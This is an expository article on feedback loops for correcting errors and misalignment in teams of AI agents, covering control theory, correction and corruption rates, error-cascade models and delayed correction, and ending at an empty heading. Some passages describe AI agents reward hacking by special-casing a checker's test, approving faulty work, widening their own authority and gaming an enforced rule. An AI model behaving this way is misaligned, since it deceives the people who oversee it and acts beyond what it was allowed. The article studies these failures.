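# Continuous feedback loops for correcting errors and misalignment in systems of AI agents

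## What a correction loop among AI agents is

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions in steps, using tools, messages and memory. When several agents work together and one agent's output becomes another's input, they form a multi-agent system. Mistakes can spread through such a system because an agent that receives a wrong figure or plan may build on it. A correction loop is a repeated cycle of observing the agents, comparing what they do with a standard, intervening where the two differ and checking the result. The corrector may be a person, another agent, an automated test or a training signal. The idea comes from control engineering, as do several of the ways it can fail.

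### One wrong assumption, from start to repair

In an invented example, a team of four agents (a planner, two workers and a checker) is writing billing software for an online shop. At step 1, the planner writes in the plan that the payment provider reports every amount in whole units of currency. This is true for yen, but the provider reports dollar amounts in cents, so a purchase of $49.99 arrives as 4999. Following the plan, worker A writes the code that stores incoming payments, and worker B writes the code that turns stored payments into invoices. B also writes tests with made-up payments in whole dollars, and the tests pass. By step 8, two modules and a set of tests are based on the planner's error, and they are all consistent with each other.

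At step 9 the checker runs the finished program on a real payment from the provider's records and gets an invoice for $4,999.00. This run is the observation. The standard is the price on the customer's order, $49.99. If the checker had used the plan as its standard, the program would have passed, because the code follows the plan exactly. The checker then decides what to correct. The wrong number appears in B's module, but the fault is in the plan, and patching only the invoices would leave wrong amounts in the database. The intervention, at step 10, is a message telling the planner to change the faulty line in the plan and worker A to divide incoming amounts by 100. Finally, the checker tests the result. The dollar invoice is now right, but a yen invoice that was right before is 100 times too small, and the cycle has to run once more before A restricts the division to currencies that have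 cents. A checking step therefore has both a correction rate (the share of wrong outputs it makes right) and a corruption rate (the share of right outputs it makes wrong).

A real team of agents at Berkeley got stuck in much the same way. *Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a planner, a hardware researcher, an implementer and a profiler were given the job of writing a fast program for a graphics chip. The chip instruction they chose needs its data in small tiles, but the implementer had laid the data out row by row, which corrupted the results without raising an error. The researcher knew the layout rule but never read the implementer's code, and neither did any other agent, though all had permission to. They sent each other messages confirming settings they already agreed on, and looked for the bug elsewhere. A single agent working alone reached its first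 correct program much sooner. The team had a standard, since it knew its output was wrong, but it lacked an observation of the data layout that caused the error.

A correction loop can also fail at the decision step. In March 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a planner, a generator and an evaluator that built web applications over several hours. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, judged them minor and approved the work anyway. The project also set a standard for the work before each stretch of coding, when the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as "done". For one feature, they listed 27 criteria. Anthropic instructed the planner to avoid technical detail because it feared that a mistake in the specification would carry through to all the later work.

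*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by engineers who run such loops at MewDesign, a company that sells an AI design product, specifies each loop by six elements: a trigger, the context the agent must reload, the limits of its authority, a verifier, a stop condition and a rule for writing the outcome back to a shared record. The paper warns against a reviewer that starts from the same premise as the builder and so repeats the builder's conclusion. It recommends using evidence from a system other than the one that acted. For instance, when a server accepts a request to install new software, that proves only that the request arrived, so the loop must separately check which version is running.

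### Feedback, gain and delay

Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) described feedback as using the difference between a part's desired and actual motion as a new input that brings the actual motion closer to the desired one. His example was a ship's steering engine, a servomechanism (a machine that drives a part toward a commanded position). Steam pushes the rudder for as long as its angle differs from the angle set at the wheel, and the rudder's movement closes the valves. If friction holds the rudder back, the difference stays large and more steam flows. This feedback is called negative because it opposes the departure from the setting. Thermostats and steam-engine governors had worked this way long before. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the new step was a wartime essay by Wiener, Bigelow and Rosenblueth that applied the same analysis to animals and people.

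Positive feedback amplifies a deviation. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) states that, among agents, errors multiply if each one triggers, on average, more than one further error. In its hypothetical example, one agent mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password and records this in a shared store. Other agents treat the entry as fact and lock accounts, and the lockouts set off thousands of alerts, each plausible by itself. Most multi-agent systems have both positive and negative feedback, since the shared files that let agents build on good work also carry bad work.

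Gain (*k*) is the size of a correction as a fraction of the observed error. A gain of 0.5 removes half the error, a gain of 1 removes all of it, and a gain above 1 overshoots. Delay (*d*) is the number of steps between an error and its correction. In the billing example, the error appears at step 1 and the correction arrives at step 10, so *d* is 9.

Delay lets more work build on an error, and it means the corrector acts on an old reading. Suppose worker A had noticed the trouble at step 9 and begun dividing by 100, while the checker, relying on a run from before that change, told worker B to divide by 100 as well. Either correction alone would be the right size, but together they bill the customer 50 cents. Wiener described the same problem in the rudder. With a delay, feedback that is too "brusque" overshoots, and each correction overshoots further the other way until the mechanism breaks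 down. In simple models, the maximum gain at which a loop stays stable for a given delay can be calculated exactly.

The analogy with control systems is imperfect in places. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) applies control terms to a language model that revises its own answers. The sensor is an error detector, and oscillation means an answer that flips between two versions. A thermostat can compare a measured temperature with a set one, but the target in *CyberCorrect* is "error-free output", and the loop contains no error-free answer to compare against. The detector therefore has to estimate the error from disagreement among repeated answers, the model's stated confidence and a check of each reasoning step. The paper also uses "overshoot" for a correction that damages right content, which is closer to corruption than to moving past a target.

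### Why an agent needs a path for feedback

Wiener describes a railway signalman who pulls levers to move distant signals and switches. Each one sends its actual state back to the tower, because a switch may have frozen or snow may have bent a signal arm, and the signalman would otherwise know only what he had ordered.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model is in the signalman's position. It has access only to the context built by its harness, the software that also carries out its tool calls, checks its outputs and decides when to retry. The model keeps nothing from one step to the next unless the harness puts it back in. If a command fails and no one passes the failure on, the model lacks the information it needs to correct the error. It can reread its own work, which gives it some feedback, but rereading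 the invoice code would not have shown worker B the problem, because the code matched the plan.

Zhang and colleagues define control lag as the number of steps between when the harness detects an anomaly (a tool failure, a malformed output, an empty result) and when a corrective signal reaches the model. In the billing example, the control lag is one step, from 9 to 10, while the delay is nine steps. A team could reduce its control lag to zero and still suffer badly from errors that trigger no alarm, such as a wrong assumption about cents.

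They also hold that a better model makes anomalies less frequent but doesn't improve the response to them, which the harness handles. Anthropic's experience fits this only in part. With a newer model, the separate evaluator became unnecessary on tasks the generator already handled well, but it was still worth using on tasks at the edge of the model's ability. So the amount of correction a team needs changes with every model upgrade.

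### Within a task, over weeks, across training

The billing repair took a few steps and changed only the work. Over weeks of use, correction also has to change the agents' memory, their instructions and the make-up of the team. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how Cursor, a coding tool company, ran hundreds of agents on a single project. They wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in close to a week, and another project took more than three weeks. Planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and at the end of each cycle a judge agent decided whether to continue. The next cycle then started fresh, which helps counter drift, a gradual departure from intended behaviour that no single step reveals. A fresh start clears the context without identifying what was wrong with it, but Lin reports that the system still needs fresh starts.

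A person often takes part in this slower loop by correcting the agent that does the correcting. Anthropic's developer read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that differed from his own, and rewrote its instructions. He repeated this several times before the grading seemed reasonable to him.

Training is slower still, but it has broader effects because it changes the model itself, and therefore every agent that later runs on it. The corrector is a training signal, such as the score from a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences. In the preface to his second edition of 1961, Wiener described an early relative of this method, a program that played checkers. It chose moves by weighing features such as the number and mobility of the pieces. From time to time it recalculated the weights from its wins and losses, and after 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer.

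The fast loop can hide faults from the slow ones. If a checker repairs the same fault in every task without reporting it, the finished work looks fine, and whoever uses that work to retrain the model has no reason to remove the fault.

### Errors and misalignment

An error is a wrong output, while misalignment means that an agent is pursuing the wrong aim. The planner's line about currency was an error, because every agent on the team was trying to produce correct invoices and did so once they had the right fact.

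If worker B instead aims to get past the checker, it can write code that recognises the checker's test payment and prints $49.99. The observed error drops to zero. If the checker switches to another payment, B adds another special case. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score an evaluator gives without doing what the evaluator was meant to measure. The loop runs as designed and each round ends in success, but B's aim stays the same because the checker compares only outputs.

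*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who work with software agents, found that they used shortcuts such as treating passing tests as a guarantee of correct code or checking the agent's plan instead of the code. Both shortcuts substitute a proxy for the intended result, which makes misalignment easier to miss. An agent can also do faultless work that nobody authorised, which testing the code would not reveal. Pang and colleagues use the term "authority drift" for cases where an agent reads a broad objective as permission to widen its task, change another worker's branch or alter the live product.

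Cao and colleagues describe the closest thing to a repair of an agent's conduct. In a separate run from the one with the stuck team, a lone agent was told to use a particular hardware instruction, but under pressure it dropped the requirement and wrote simpler code. A supervising agent then added a second agent, the "Disciplinarian", which blocked any change that broke the rule. The next version was the first correct program to use the instruction, but it was slower: its score, relative to the speed of an expert-written program, fell from 0.15 to 0.065. A loop that judged changes only by speed would have rejected this version, yet later teams built on it and ended up faster than the expert program as used in production. The supervisor also had to block one attempt to game the rule, which suggests that the agents followed it because it was enforced, and that their aim may not have changed.

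### What the different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical model can show that, under its assumptions, errors shrink from any starting point at a given gain and delay, which no number of trials could prove. It does not establish that a team of language models has a single, steady gain. Zhang and colleagues define stability as a distance from the goal that does not grow on average, but they do not specify how to measure that distance for a given task, and they did not measure control lag in their own experiment.

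That experiment tested three models under three harnesses on the same 100 coding tasks, twice each. Moving from the middle harness to the fullest one mainly added self-checks, error detection and rollback to earlier states, and it raised success by 9, 5 and 1.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Because each model attempted the same tasks under every harness, the experiment supports attributing these gains to the harness. Public leaderboards can't support this, since different teams built the harnesses behind the scores. Still, the fullest harness added several features at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The 1.5-point gain is also only three successes in 200 attempts, and results from tasks limited to 50 steps tell us little about weeks of use.

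Simulations can cover weeks of operation. A researcher can run hundreds of rounds, plant a fault, and repeat the run with one thing changed. But simulated users and surroundings behave as their designer made them behave, so a loop that works in simulation may fail with real users and surroundings. As a compromise, Telukunta and colleagues recommend that a company replay recorded traffic through its whole set of agents before release.

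Records of running systems come from real conditions but lack a comparison. Pang and colleagues examined 50 records that their agents left over three days in July 2026. Five code changes reached a lock for test release; three went through and two stopped. In one episode, a new version of the code appeared after approval, and the reviewing agent refused to reuse the old test results. The safeguard therefore worked once in a commercial product. These records are not enough to determine how often it would fail or whether a simpler arrangement would have done as well. The system's main designer also extracted and analysed the records.

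## Mathematical models of how errors spread and are repaired

### One check, two rates

The simplest model of a correction loop takes a single checking step and sorts outputs into right and wrong. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are right before the check, *c* the correction rate (wrong made right) and *γ* the corruption rate (right made wrong). Wrong outputs make up 1 − *p* of the total, so the check gains (1 − *p*)*c* and loses *pγ*:

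success after − success before = (1 − *p*)*c* − *pγ*

This is an accounting identity, so it holds exactly for any set of outputs graded by the same rule before and after the check. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses it as the basis for a measurement method called the paired audit, which records whether each task's output was right before the check and whether it was right after.

A check increases the share of correct outputs only if *c* > *γp*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of outputs that are correct before the check, *c* is the share of wrong outputs it repairs, and *γ* is the share of correct outputs it breaks. The multiplier *p*/(1 − *p*) is 3 when 75% of outputs start out correct and 19 when 95% do. At 95%, a checker that breaks more than one in 19 correct outputs does net harm even if it repairs every wrong one.

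In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models revise their own answers without any new information. On yes/no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones. On school maths problems, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B also repaired 35% but spoiled 19.1%. Revision lowered the larger model's accuracy by 1.1 percentage points and raised the smaller model's by 25.5. The larger model started with 89% of its answers right, so it needed to repair 46% of its wrong answers to break even. The smaller one started with 17% right and needed to repair only 4%. A checker that once helped can therefore become harmful when someone upgrades the agents it checks, even if the checker stays the same.

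Published evaluations often give only the accuracy before and after review, which isn't enough to work out how often a model corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Reitich gives the example of a test by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school maths problems and the number it got right fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 may have corrected none of the nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or corrected all nine and spoiled 17, so its correction rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

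Reitich's own experiment used 500 arithmetic problems and two models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. One model wrote a worked solution, and the other solved the same problem with that solution in its prompt. Given Mistral's solutions, Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but corrupted 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and corrupted 10 of its 173 right ones, raising its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%. Even so, Mistral with Llama's solutions got 426 problems right, only seven more than Llama alone.

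### A pipeline of ten agents

Suppose ten agents work in sequence, each does its part correctly 98% of the time, and the product is right only if all ten parts are. If failures are independent, the team succeeds 0.98¹⁰ = 81.7% of the time. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly uses this example to argue for a check at every handoff. With checks that repair 90% of errors, each step succeeds 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 99.8% of the time, and the team succeeds 98.0% of the time.

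The article's formula leaves out the chance that a check breaks good work. If the same check also breaks 2% of good work, each step succeeds 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 97.84% of the time, compared with 98% without a check, and the team's success falls to 80.4%. At *p* = 0.98, correct steps outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1, so a check that repairs 90% of errors must break less than 1.84% of good work to be worth having, even if it costs nothing to run.

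Where the check goes also matters. If the team drops the ten checks and runs one, with the same two rates, on the finished product, success rises from 81.7% to 96.5%, because the finished product is more likely than any single step to contain an error that the check can repair. This calculation is generous because it assumes that the check can still repair 90% of errors after up to nine other agents have built on them.

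Agents that run on the same model may fail on the same tasks, so independence is a strong assumption. If all ten failed on the same 2% of tasks, the team would succeed 98% of the time, so the product rule can underestimate the team's success rate. Assuming independence can also overestimate how many errors a checker corrects, because a checker that shares a worker's blind spot corrects a smaller share of that worker's errors than of errors in general.

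### Repeating the check

If a team runs the check again on the result, and both rates stay the same, the share of right outputs after each round is

*p*(next) = *c* + (1 − *c* − *γ*)*p*

Accuracy settles at *c*/(*c* + *γ*), where the check repairs as many outputs as it breaks, and each round multiplies the distance from that limit by 1 − *c* − *γ*. The exceptions are a check that changes nothing and one that reverses every output. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula for models that revise their own answers. The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy, so repeated checking lowers accuracy that starts above the limit and raises accuracy that starts below it.

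The limit *c*/(*c* + *γ*) is also the break-even point, so a check helps when the success rate is below it and harms when the rate is above it. For the pipeline check that breaks 2% of good work, the limit is 0.9/0.92 = 97.8%, just under the 98% that the agents reach without the check. If a check never breaks good work, the limit is 100% for any correction rate above zero, though a low rate takes many rounds to approach it.

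Applied to Reitich's counts, the formula gives these limits:

| Solver and helper | Right before | *c* | *γ* | Right after one round | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, given Mistral's solutions | 83.8% | 32/81 = 39.5% | 114/419 = 27.2% | 67.4% | 59.2% |
| Mistral, given Llama's solutions | 34.6% | 263/327 = 80.4% | 10/173 = 5.8% | 85.2% | 93.3% |

These limits are unlikely to be good forecasts, because a second identical round of this experiment should give the same answers as the first. The solver's prompt contains the problem and the helper's solution but not the solver's previous answer, and neither model samples at random. Both rates would therefore drop to zero, leaving Llama at 67.4% and Mistral at 85.2%.

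Even when each round starts from the latest answer, the rates can change because the mix of wrong answers changes. Suppose half of 100 wrong answers are easy to repair and half are hard, and a checker repairs 80% of the easy ones and none of the hard ones. It repairs 40 in the first round, a correction rate of 40%. Only ten of the remaining 60 are easy, so it repairs eight in the next round, a rate of about 13%. A forecast based on the first round's rate would have been 24 repairs.

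Reitich's tests show how much the mix of problem depths can affect the accuracy of predictions. The arithmetic problems had five depths, based on how many layers of operations they nest. For Mistral with Llama's help, Reitich estimated one pair of rates on two samples of problems and used it to predict accuracy on a third. When the third sample had the same mix of depths, the average error was 0.8 percentage points. When Reitich reweighted it to contain only one depth, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each depth roughly halved that error.

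The mix was not much of a problem when the effect was large. For Llama with Mistral's help, the estimated rates predicted a loss at every depth, and a team that left Mistral out because of that prediction would have avoided a 20-point drop.

Reitich also tested whether the rates of successive steps can be combined. Mistral answered a problem, then answered it again after seeing Llama's solution, and a third model, Qwen 2.5, kept or replaced the second answer. Combining the rates assumes that the result of Qwen's step doesn't depend on an answer's history. For example, a correct answer should be equally likely to stay correct whether Mistral got it right at first or only with Llama's help. Within a sample, the computed probabilities were close to the observed ones on average, but the largest gap was 13 percentage points. On a new sample, a single set of combined rates for all problems overestimated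 final accuracy by 12 points on pairs of linear equations and by 11 on the deepest arithmetic, and underestimated it on the easier arithmetic. Using separate rates for each group of problems reduced the two overestimates to 2 and 6 points.

The rates also depend on what else is in the prompt. Reitich had Llama revise 357 Python programs that already passed their tests. Llama broke 28 of them when the prompt contained only the task and the program, and 100 when it also included material written by Mistral.

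Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence for the other side. They measured the two rates in a single round of self-revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, for a selection of eight models and eight sets of questions. The predictions were close to the measured accuracy. For Llama3-8B, the rates hardly changed between rounds, and accuracy ended at the same level whether the researchers started it at 0% or 100%. Their procedure suits the formula because the model received only the question and its latest answer in each round.

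Other measurements are less consistent. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model gained very little after the first round, while GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving through the third. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models checking their own answers broke more answers than they fixed as the rounds went on. The long-run limit is therefore a fair forecast for a fixed set of questions under a fixed prompt. A team of agents whose tasks, files and messages change every round would have to keep remeasuring its rates.

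### Errors that pass from agent to agent

So far *γ* has been a fixed property of the check. In a team, right work often goes wrong because an agent reads something wrong. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this kind of spread, called an error cascade, by following one false claim through a network of agents. Let *sᵢ*(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* relies on the claim in round *t*. Let *q* be the chance that the error passes along a link in one round, and *r* the recovery rate, the chance that an agent relying on the claim drops it. Then

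*sᵢ*(*t*+1) = (1 − *r*)*sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − *q sⱼ*(*t*))]

The product runs over every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. Each factor is the chance that *j* does not pass the error on, so the product is the chance that none of them does, and the bracket is the chance that at least one does. This is the two-rate identity written for errors instead of successes. The recovery rate *r* takes the place of *c*, and the bracket takes the place of *γ*, which now rises with the number of neighbours that hold the claim. The equation also assumes that each neighbour influences agent *i* independently.

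When the claim is new, every *s* is small. The bracket is then close to *q* times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities, and 1 − *sᵢ* is close to 1, which leaves

*sᵢ*(*t*+1) ≈ (1 − *r*)*sᵢ*(*t*) + *q* Σⱼ *sⱼ*(*t*)

Whether the error grows depends on the network. A matrix can represent the links, with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. Its spectral radius, *ρ*, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, and is the long-run factor by which the number of possible message routes grows with each extra step. In a full mesh of five agents, each message reaches four others, so *ρ* is 4. In a star, the hub's message reaches four workers, but each worker can reply only to the hub, so the number of routes multiplies by 4 every two steps and *ρ* is 2. The error's long-run growth factor per round is 1 − *r* + *qρ*, so the error grows when *qρ* > *r*.

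To estimate *q* and *r*, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in teams of five agents and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds. They did this 20 times for each topology, the pattern of who receives whose messages. The spectral radii below follow from the topologies, and the other columns are the paper's results.

| Topology | *ρ* | Fitted *q* | Fitted *r* | Final share of agents with the codeword |
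|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with random links back | 0 to 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Full mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The mesh has the lowest *q*, but almost all its agents still end up with the codeword because each has four chances per round to pick it up. The fitted curves follow the observed ones closely, but each fit adjusts two numbers to match only four points, so a close match is easy to get. The recovery rates need even more caution because a codeword is neither true nor false, which gives an agent no reason to drop it. A value of *r* near zero is therefore weak evidence about how teams recover from real mistakes.

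Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to logs of working teams into which they had injected false claims. The fit was much looser, and *q* varied even between teams with the same topology. The software frameworks CrewAI and LangGraph both arrange agents in a star, but *q* was 0.22 for CrewAI and 0.47 for LangGraph. The false claim reached the final product in 42% of CrewAI runs and in nearly all LangGraph runs. A value of *q* measured on one team is therefore a poor guide to another team with the same topology.

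### Where the threshold fails

The value of *qρ* is 1.34 for the star and 1.48 for the mesh, both far above *r*, and the codeword spread in both. In the one-way chain, messages never come back, so no routes are left after four steps and *ρ* is 0. This puts *qρ* below *r* = 0.005, so the criterion predicts that the error will die out, but the codeword reached 92% of the agents.

The full equation can account for this, because the spectral radius describes only what happens after many rounds. At a recovery rate of 0.005, an agent keeps an error for 200 rounds on average, and the experiment lasted only five. At *q* = 0.92, an error has a 0.92⁴ = 72% chance of travelling from the first agent to the fifth in a single pass. An error can fill a short chain even if each agent misleads only one other. Coverage was lower, at 82%, in the version with links back up the chain, although such links should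 spread errors further, since a single one raises *ρ* to 1 and changes the prediction from decay to growth.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) derive a closely related threshold in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. Their threshold requires an irreducible network, in which a message can get from any agent to any other by some route, so it excludes the chain. They also point out that temporary growth and the final size of a cascade can depend on topology in ways the threshold does not capture.

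Xie and colleagues do not state this condition. They notice that the ratio *qρ*/*r* becomes unusable when *r* is close to zero and fall back on the inequality *qρ* > *r*, but the chain does not satisfy that either. They report the margin, *qρ* − *r*, only for a star and a mesh. Their fit for the chain starts every agent at the average coverage seen in the first round instead of placing the error with one agent, so it can match the curve without testing whether a single error grows. In their section on limitations, they call the criterion a heuristic and "not a deployment guarantee or calibrated risk predictor", and the chain shows that this warning is needed.

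The threshold can also mislead in the other direction, by predicting growth when errors barely spread. Xie and colleagues built a filter that traces where each claim came from and blocks those that fail its checks. In a star-shaped LangGraph network, the strictest version cut final coverage from 80% to 4%. The margin fell from 0.65 to 0.07 but stayed positive, so the criterion still predicted growth, though that growth was too slow to matter in a run of that length. The fitted *q*, which fell from 0.42 to 0.04, summarizes the improvement better.

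The fitted *r* also fell, from 0.08 to zero, although the filter was partly meant to increase recovery. The fit evidently can't separate errors that the filter blocked from errors that agents later dropped. For a short one-way pipeline, calculating how far an error is likely to travel is more useful than using the threshold.

### How many links a team should have

Having fewer links between agents limits the spread of errors, but links also let agents compare answers. Niu and colleagues weigh these two effects against each other. In their model, each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and those of its neighbours. With 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time on their own, an agent needs 16 neighbours for the vote to be right 90% of the time.

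The model measures the harm from an error by counting how many further agents one wrong agent misleads before it is corrected. In one example, a wrong agent makes 0.12 effective exposures per link, and one exposure in three leads the recipient to adopt the claim, so each link adds 0.04 to the count. Safety requires a count below 1, which allows up to 24 neighbours per agent, and accuracy requires at least 16, so a team with 16 to 24 meets both requirements. If two exposures in three succeed, 16 neighbours already give a count of 1.28, and no network in the model is both accurate and safe. Agents can make both possible again by verifying a fact before the false version arrives, rejecting the false claim before passing it on, or repairing it sooner afterwards.

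The upper limit on links depends on how agents communicate. If each agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its recipients, adding recipients weakens each link, and the threshold no longer depends on how dense the network is.

Niu and colleagues also ran 21,000 simulated cascades, which show that crossing the threshold makes an outbreak more likely but not certain. When one exposure in three succeeded, the claim spread to at least seven of the 32 agents in 4.6% of runs with 16 neighbours (a count of 0.64, below the threshold) and in 19.6% of runs with 30 neighbours (a count of 1.20, above it).

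In a small test with a real model, six copies of grok-4.3 worked on 36 invented tasks, and the researchers planted a false claim with one of them. When each agent had two, four or five neighbours, an average of 0.67, 1.33 or 1.67 neighbours adopted the claim in the first step, a third of those exposed in each case. The design largely determined this result, because each prompt stated how reliable the agent's own source and the incoming claim were, and the model followed those figures in all 420 decisions. The test confirms that more links mean more exposure, but it does not measure how often agents adopt each other's mistakes in ordinary work.

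The voting part of the model has not been tested on real agents, and it again assumes that agents make errors independently. Agents that share a model's blind spots would gain less from each extra neighbour than the calculation assumes, but would still pass errors along every link. In that case, the safe range would be narrower than 16 to 24 neighbours, and there may be no safe number at all.

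## Mathematical models of correction that comes late or too strongly

The models so far sort outputs into right and wrong, but many errors also have a size and a direction. A cost estimate, for example, can be too high or too low, so a correction can overshoot. The gain *k* and the delay *d* determine whether the estimate then settles or keeps swinging.

### One error, corrected on old readings

Suppose a team keeps a running estimate, and *x*(*t*) is its error at step *t*. At each step, a checker tells the team to take off a share *k* of the error it has measured, but the measurement is *d* steps old:

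*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t* − *d*)

With *k* = 0.8 and no delay, each step cuts the error to a fifth, from 1 to 0.2 to 0.04. Now suppose the delay is *d* = 2 steps and the error has been 1 for some time. The first correction leaves 0.2. The next two measurements date from before that correction, so the checker subtracts 0.8 twice more, and the error goes to −0.6 and then −1.4. At the fourth step the checker receives the 0.2 measurement and subtracts another 0.16, which gives −1.56. The corrections then change direction, but they still lag by two steps, so the error reaches 2.15 at step 8 and −3.20 at step 13, with each swing wider than the last.

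The swings die out only if *k* is below 2·sin(π/(4*d* + 2)). This limit comes from solutions in which each step multiplies the error by a fixed number *z*, which may be complex. The rule then becomes *z*^(*d*+1) = *z*^*d* − *k*, and the error dies out if every solution has a size below 1. As *k* rises from zero, the first solutions to reach size 1 are a pair at angles of ±π/(2*d* + 1), and the distance from either of them to the number 1 is the limit on *k*.

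| Delay *d* | Largest *k* with no overshoot | Limit on *k* for swings to die out | Steps per full swing at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.618 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.285 | 22 |

When *k* lies between the values in the two middle columns, the error overshoots but the swings shrink. With *k* = 0.5 and *d* = 2, for example, an error of 1 falls to −0.75, climbs back to 0.56 and then fades. For long delays the limit is close to π/(2*d* + 1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the gain a team can safely use.

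When a company's response time sets the delay and the team can't shorten it, the team can correct a smaller share of the error at a time, or wait until measurements show the result of one correction before making the next. A checker that waits can keep *k* = 0.8 at a delay of 2, and the error will shrink to a fifth of its size every three steps.

### A team that averages its opinions

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*, extends this rule to a network. The paper appeared in June, and Itkin revised it heavily in September. In the model, a few agents, the correctors, always hold the truth. Every other agent moves towards its neighbours' opinions in each round, while a separate check pulls it towards the truth using readings *d* rounds old. Faulty agents may add a constant push in the wrong direction. If *e* is the list of the ordinary agents' errors,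 then

*e*(*t*+1) = *e*(*t*) − *ηLe*(*t*) − *k* *e*(*t* − *d*) + *ηg*

Here *η* is how far an agent moves toward each neighbour per round, as a fraction of their disagreement, *Le* contains the sum of each agent's disagreements with its neighbours (including any correctors), and *g* is the faulty agents' influence.

An example with two agents shows how this splits into simpler problems. Agents A and B are linked to each other and to a corrector, and *η* is 0.2. If both are too high by 1, they agree, so only the corrector moves them, and averaging leaves 80% of the error. If A is too high by 1 and B is too low by 1, they also pull each other back, and averaging leaves only 40%. Any pair of errors is a mixture of these two patterns. For example, if A is too high by 2 and B is right, the mixture is one unit of each.

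The patterns, which mathematicians call modes, don't affect each other. Each follows the one-error rule with a single change:

*x*(*t*+1) = *a* *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t* − *d*)

The number *a* is the share of the pattern that remains after one round of averaging. At a delay of 2, the limit on *k* is (√(*a*² + 4) − *a*)/2, which is 0.677 for the shared error and 0.820 for the opposed one, so *k* must stay below 0.677 for the team as a whole.

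In general, the mode that averaging removes most slowly sets the limit, as long as *η* is small enough to keep every *a* between 0 and 1. In a team, this mode tends to be the error that most agents share. Adding correctors makes the slowest mode decay faster. If B loses its link to the corrector, the limit in the example falls from 0.677 to 0.640.

The split requires that influence between agents be mutual and that the check use the same gain for every agent. The model does not cover a pipeline in which work passes from planner to worker to checker, as in the billing example.

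### Late messages and constant bias

If messages between agents are also late, averaging becomes a delayed correction too. When messages and the check have the same delay, the strengths of averaging and the check add up, and *ημ* + *k* must stay below 2·sin(π/(4*d* + 2)) for every mode. Here *μ* measures how strongly the network acts on the mode, and it is 1 for the shared error in the example and 3 for the opposed one.

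When every message is two rounds old, the opposed error sets the limit instead. It already uses 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 of the available gain of 0.618, so the check can have a gain of at most 0.018, compared with 0.677 when messages arrive without delay. Two agents that each react to the other's old position keep moving past each other, and the check adds to the overshoot.

Itkin called equal delays the worst possible design in June but dropped that claim in the September version, and the example shows why. If messages were five rounds old, 0.6 would exceed the limit of 0.285 before the check acted, however fast the check was.

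Even when correction is stable, the team can settle on a wrong estimate. In the one-error rule, suppose something pushes the estimate up by *b* at every step. The error stops changing when the correction cancels the push, which happens at *x* = *b*/*k*. With *b* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.5, the estimate settles 0.2 too high. The delay doesn't affect this final error, because once the error stops changing, an old reading equals a new one.

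The delay affects the remaining error indirectly, by limiting the gain. At a delay of 2, no stable gain can bring the error below 0.1/0.618 = 0.16, and at a delay of 5 the minimum is 0.35. Similarly, a stable team in the network converges to partly wrong beliefs as long as the faulty agents keep pushing.

### Where to put a few correctors

A team with only a few correctors has to choose which agents get them. Itkin uses a greedy method that places the first corrector where it most reduces a chosen measure of error, then places each later one where it most reduces that measure given the correctors already in place. The measure, called coherence, is the sum of the diagonal entries of (*L* + *W* + *κI*)⁻¹, where *W* represents the correctors and *κ* is *k*/*η*. Each diagonal entry is how far an agent's belief ends up from the truth when a steady push of size 1 acts on that agent.

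Each extra corrector lowers coherence by less when others are already in place. For measures with this property, the greedy rule achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the reduction from the best possible placement.

The guarantee covers only the reduction in coherence, not the team's average squared error, its random fluctuations under delay or its limit on *k*. It is also weak in practice. Itkin's example has three groups of five agents, each group fully connected and joined to the next by a bridge. Eight correctors lowered coherence from 9.1 to 2.3 with the greedy rule, to 2.5 with random placement and to 2.9 when they went to the agents with the most links. No placement could remove more than 9.1, so random placement, which removed 6.6, already exceeded the 63% of the best possible reduction that the theorem guarantees. Nobody has tried the greedy rule on language-model agents.

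### Tests of the limit

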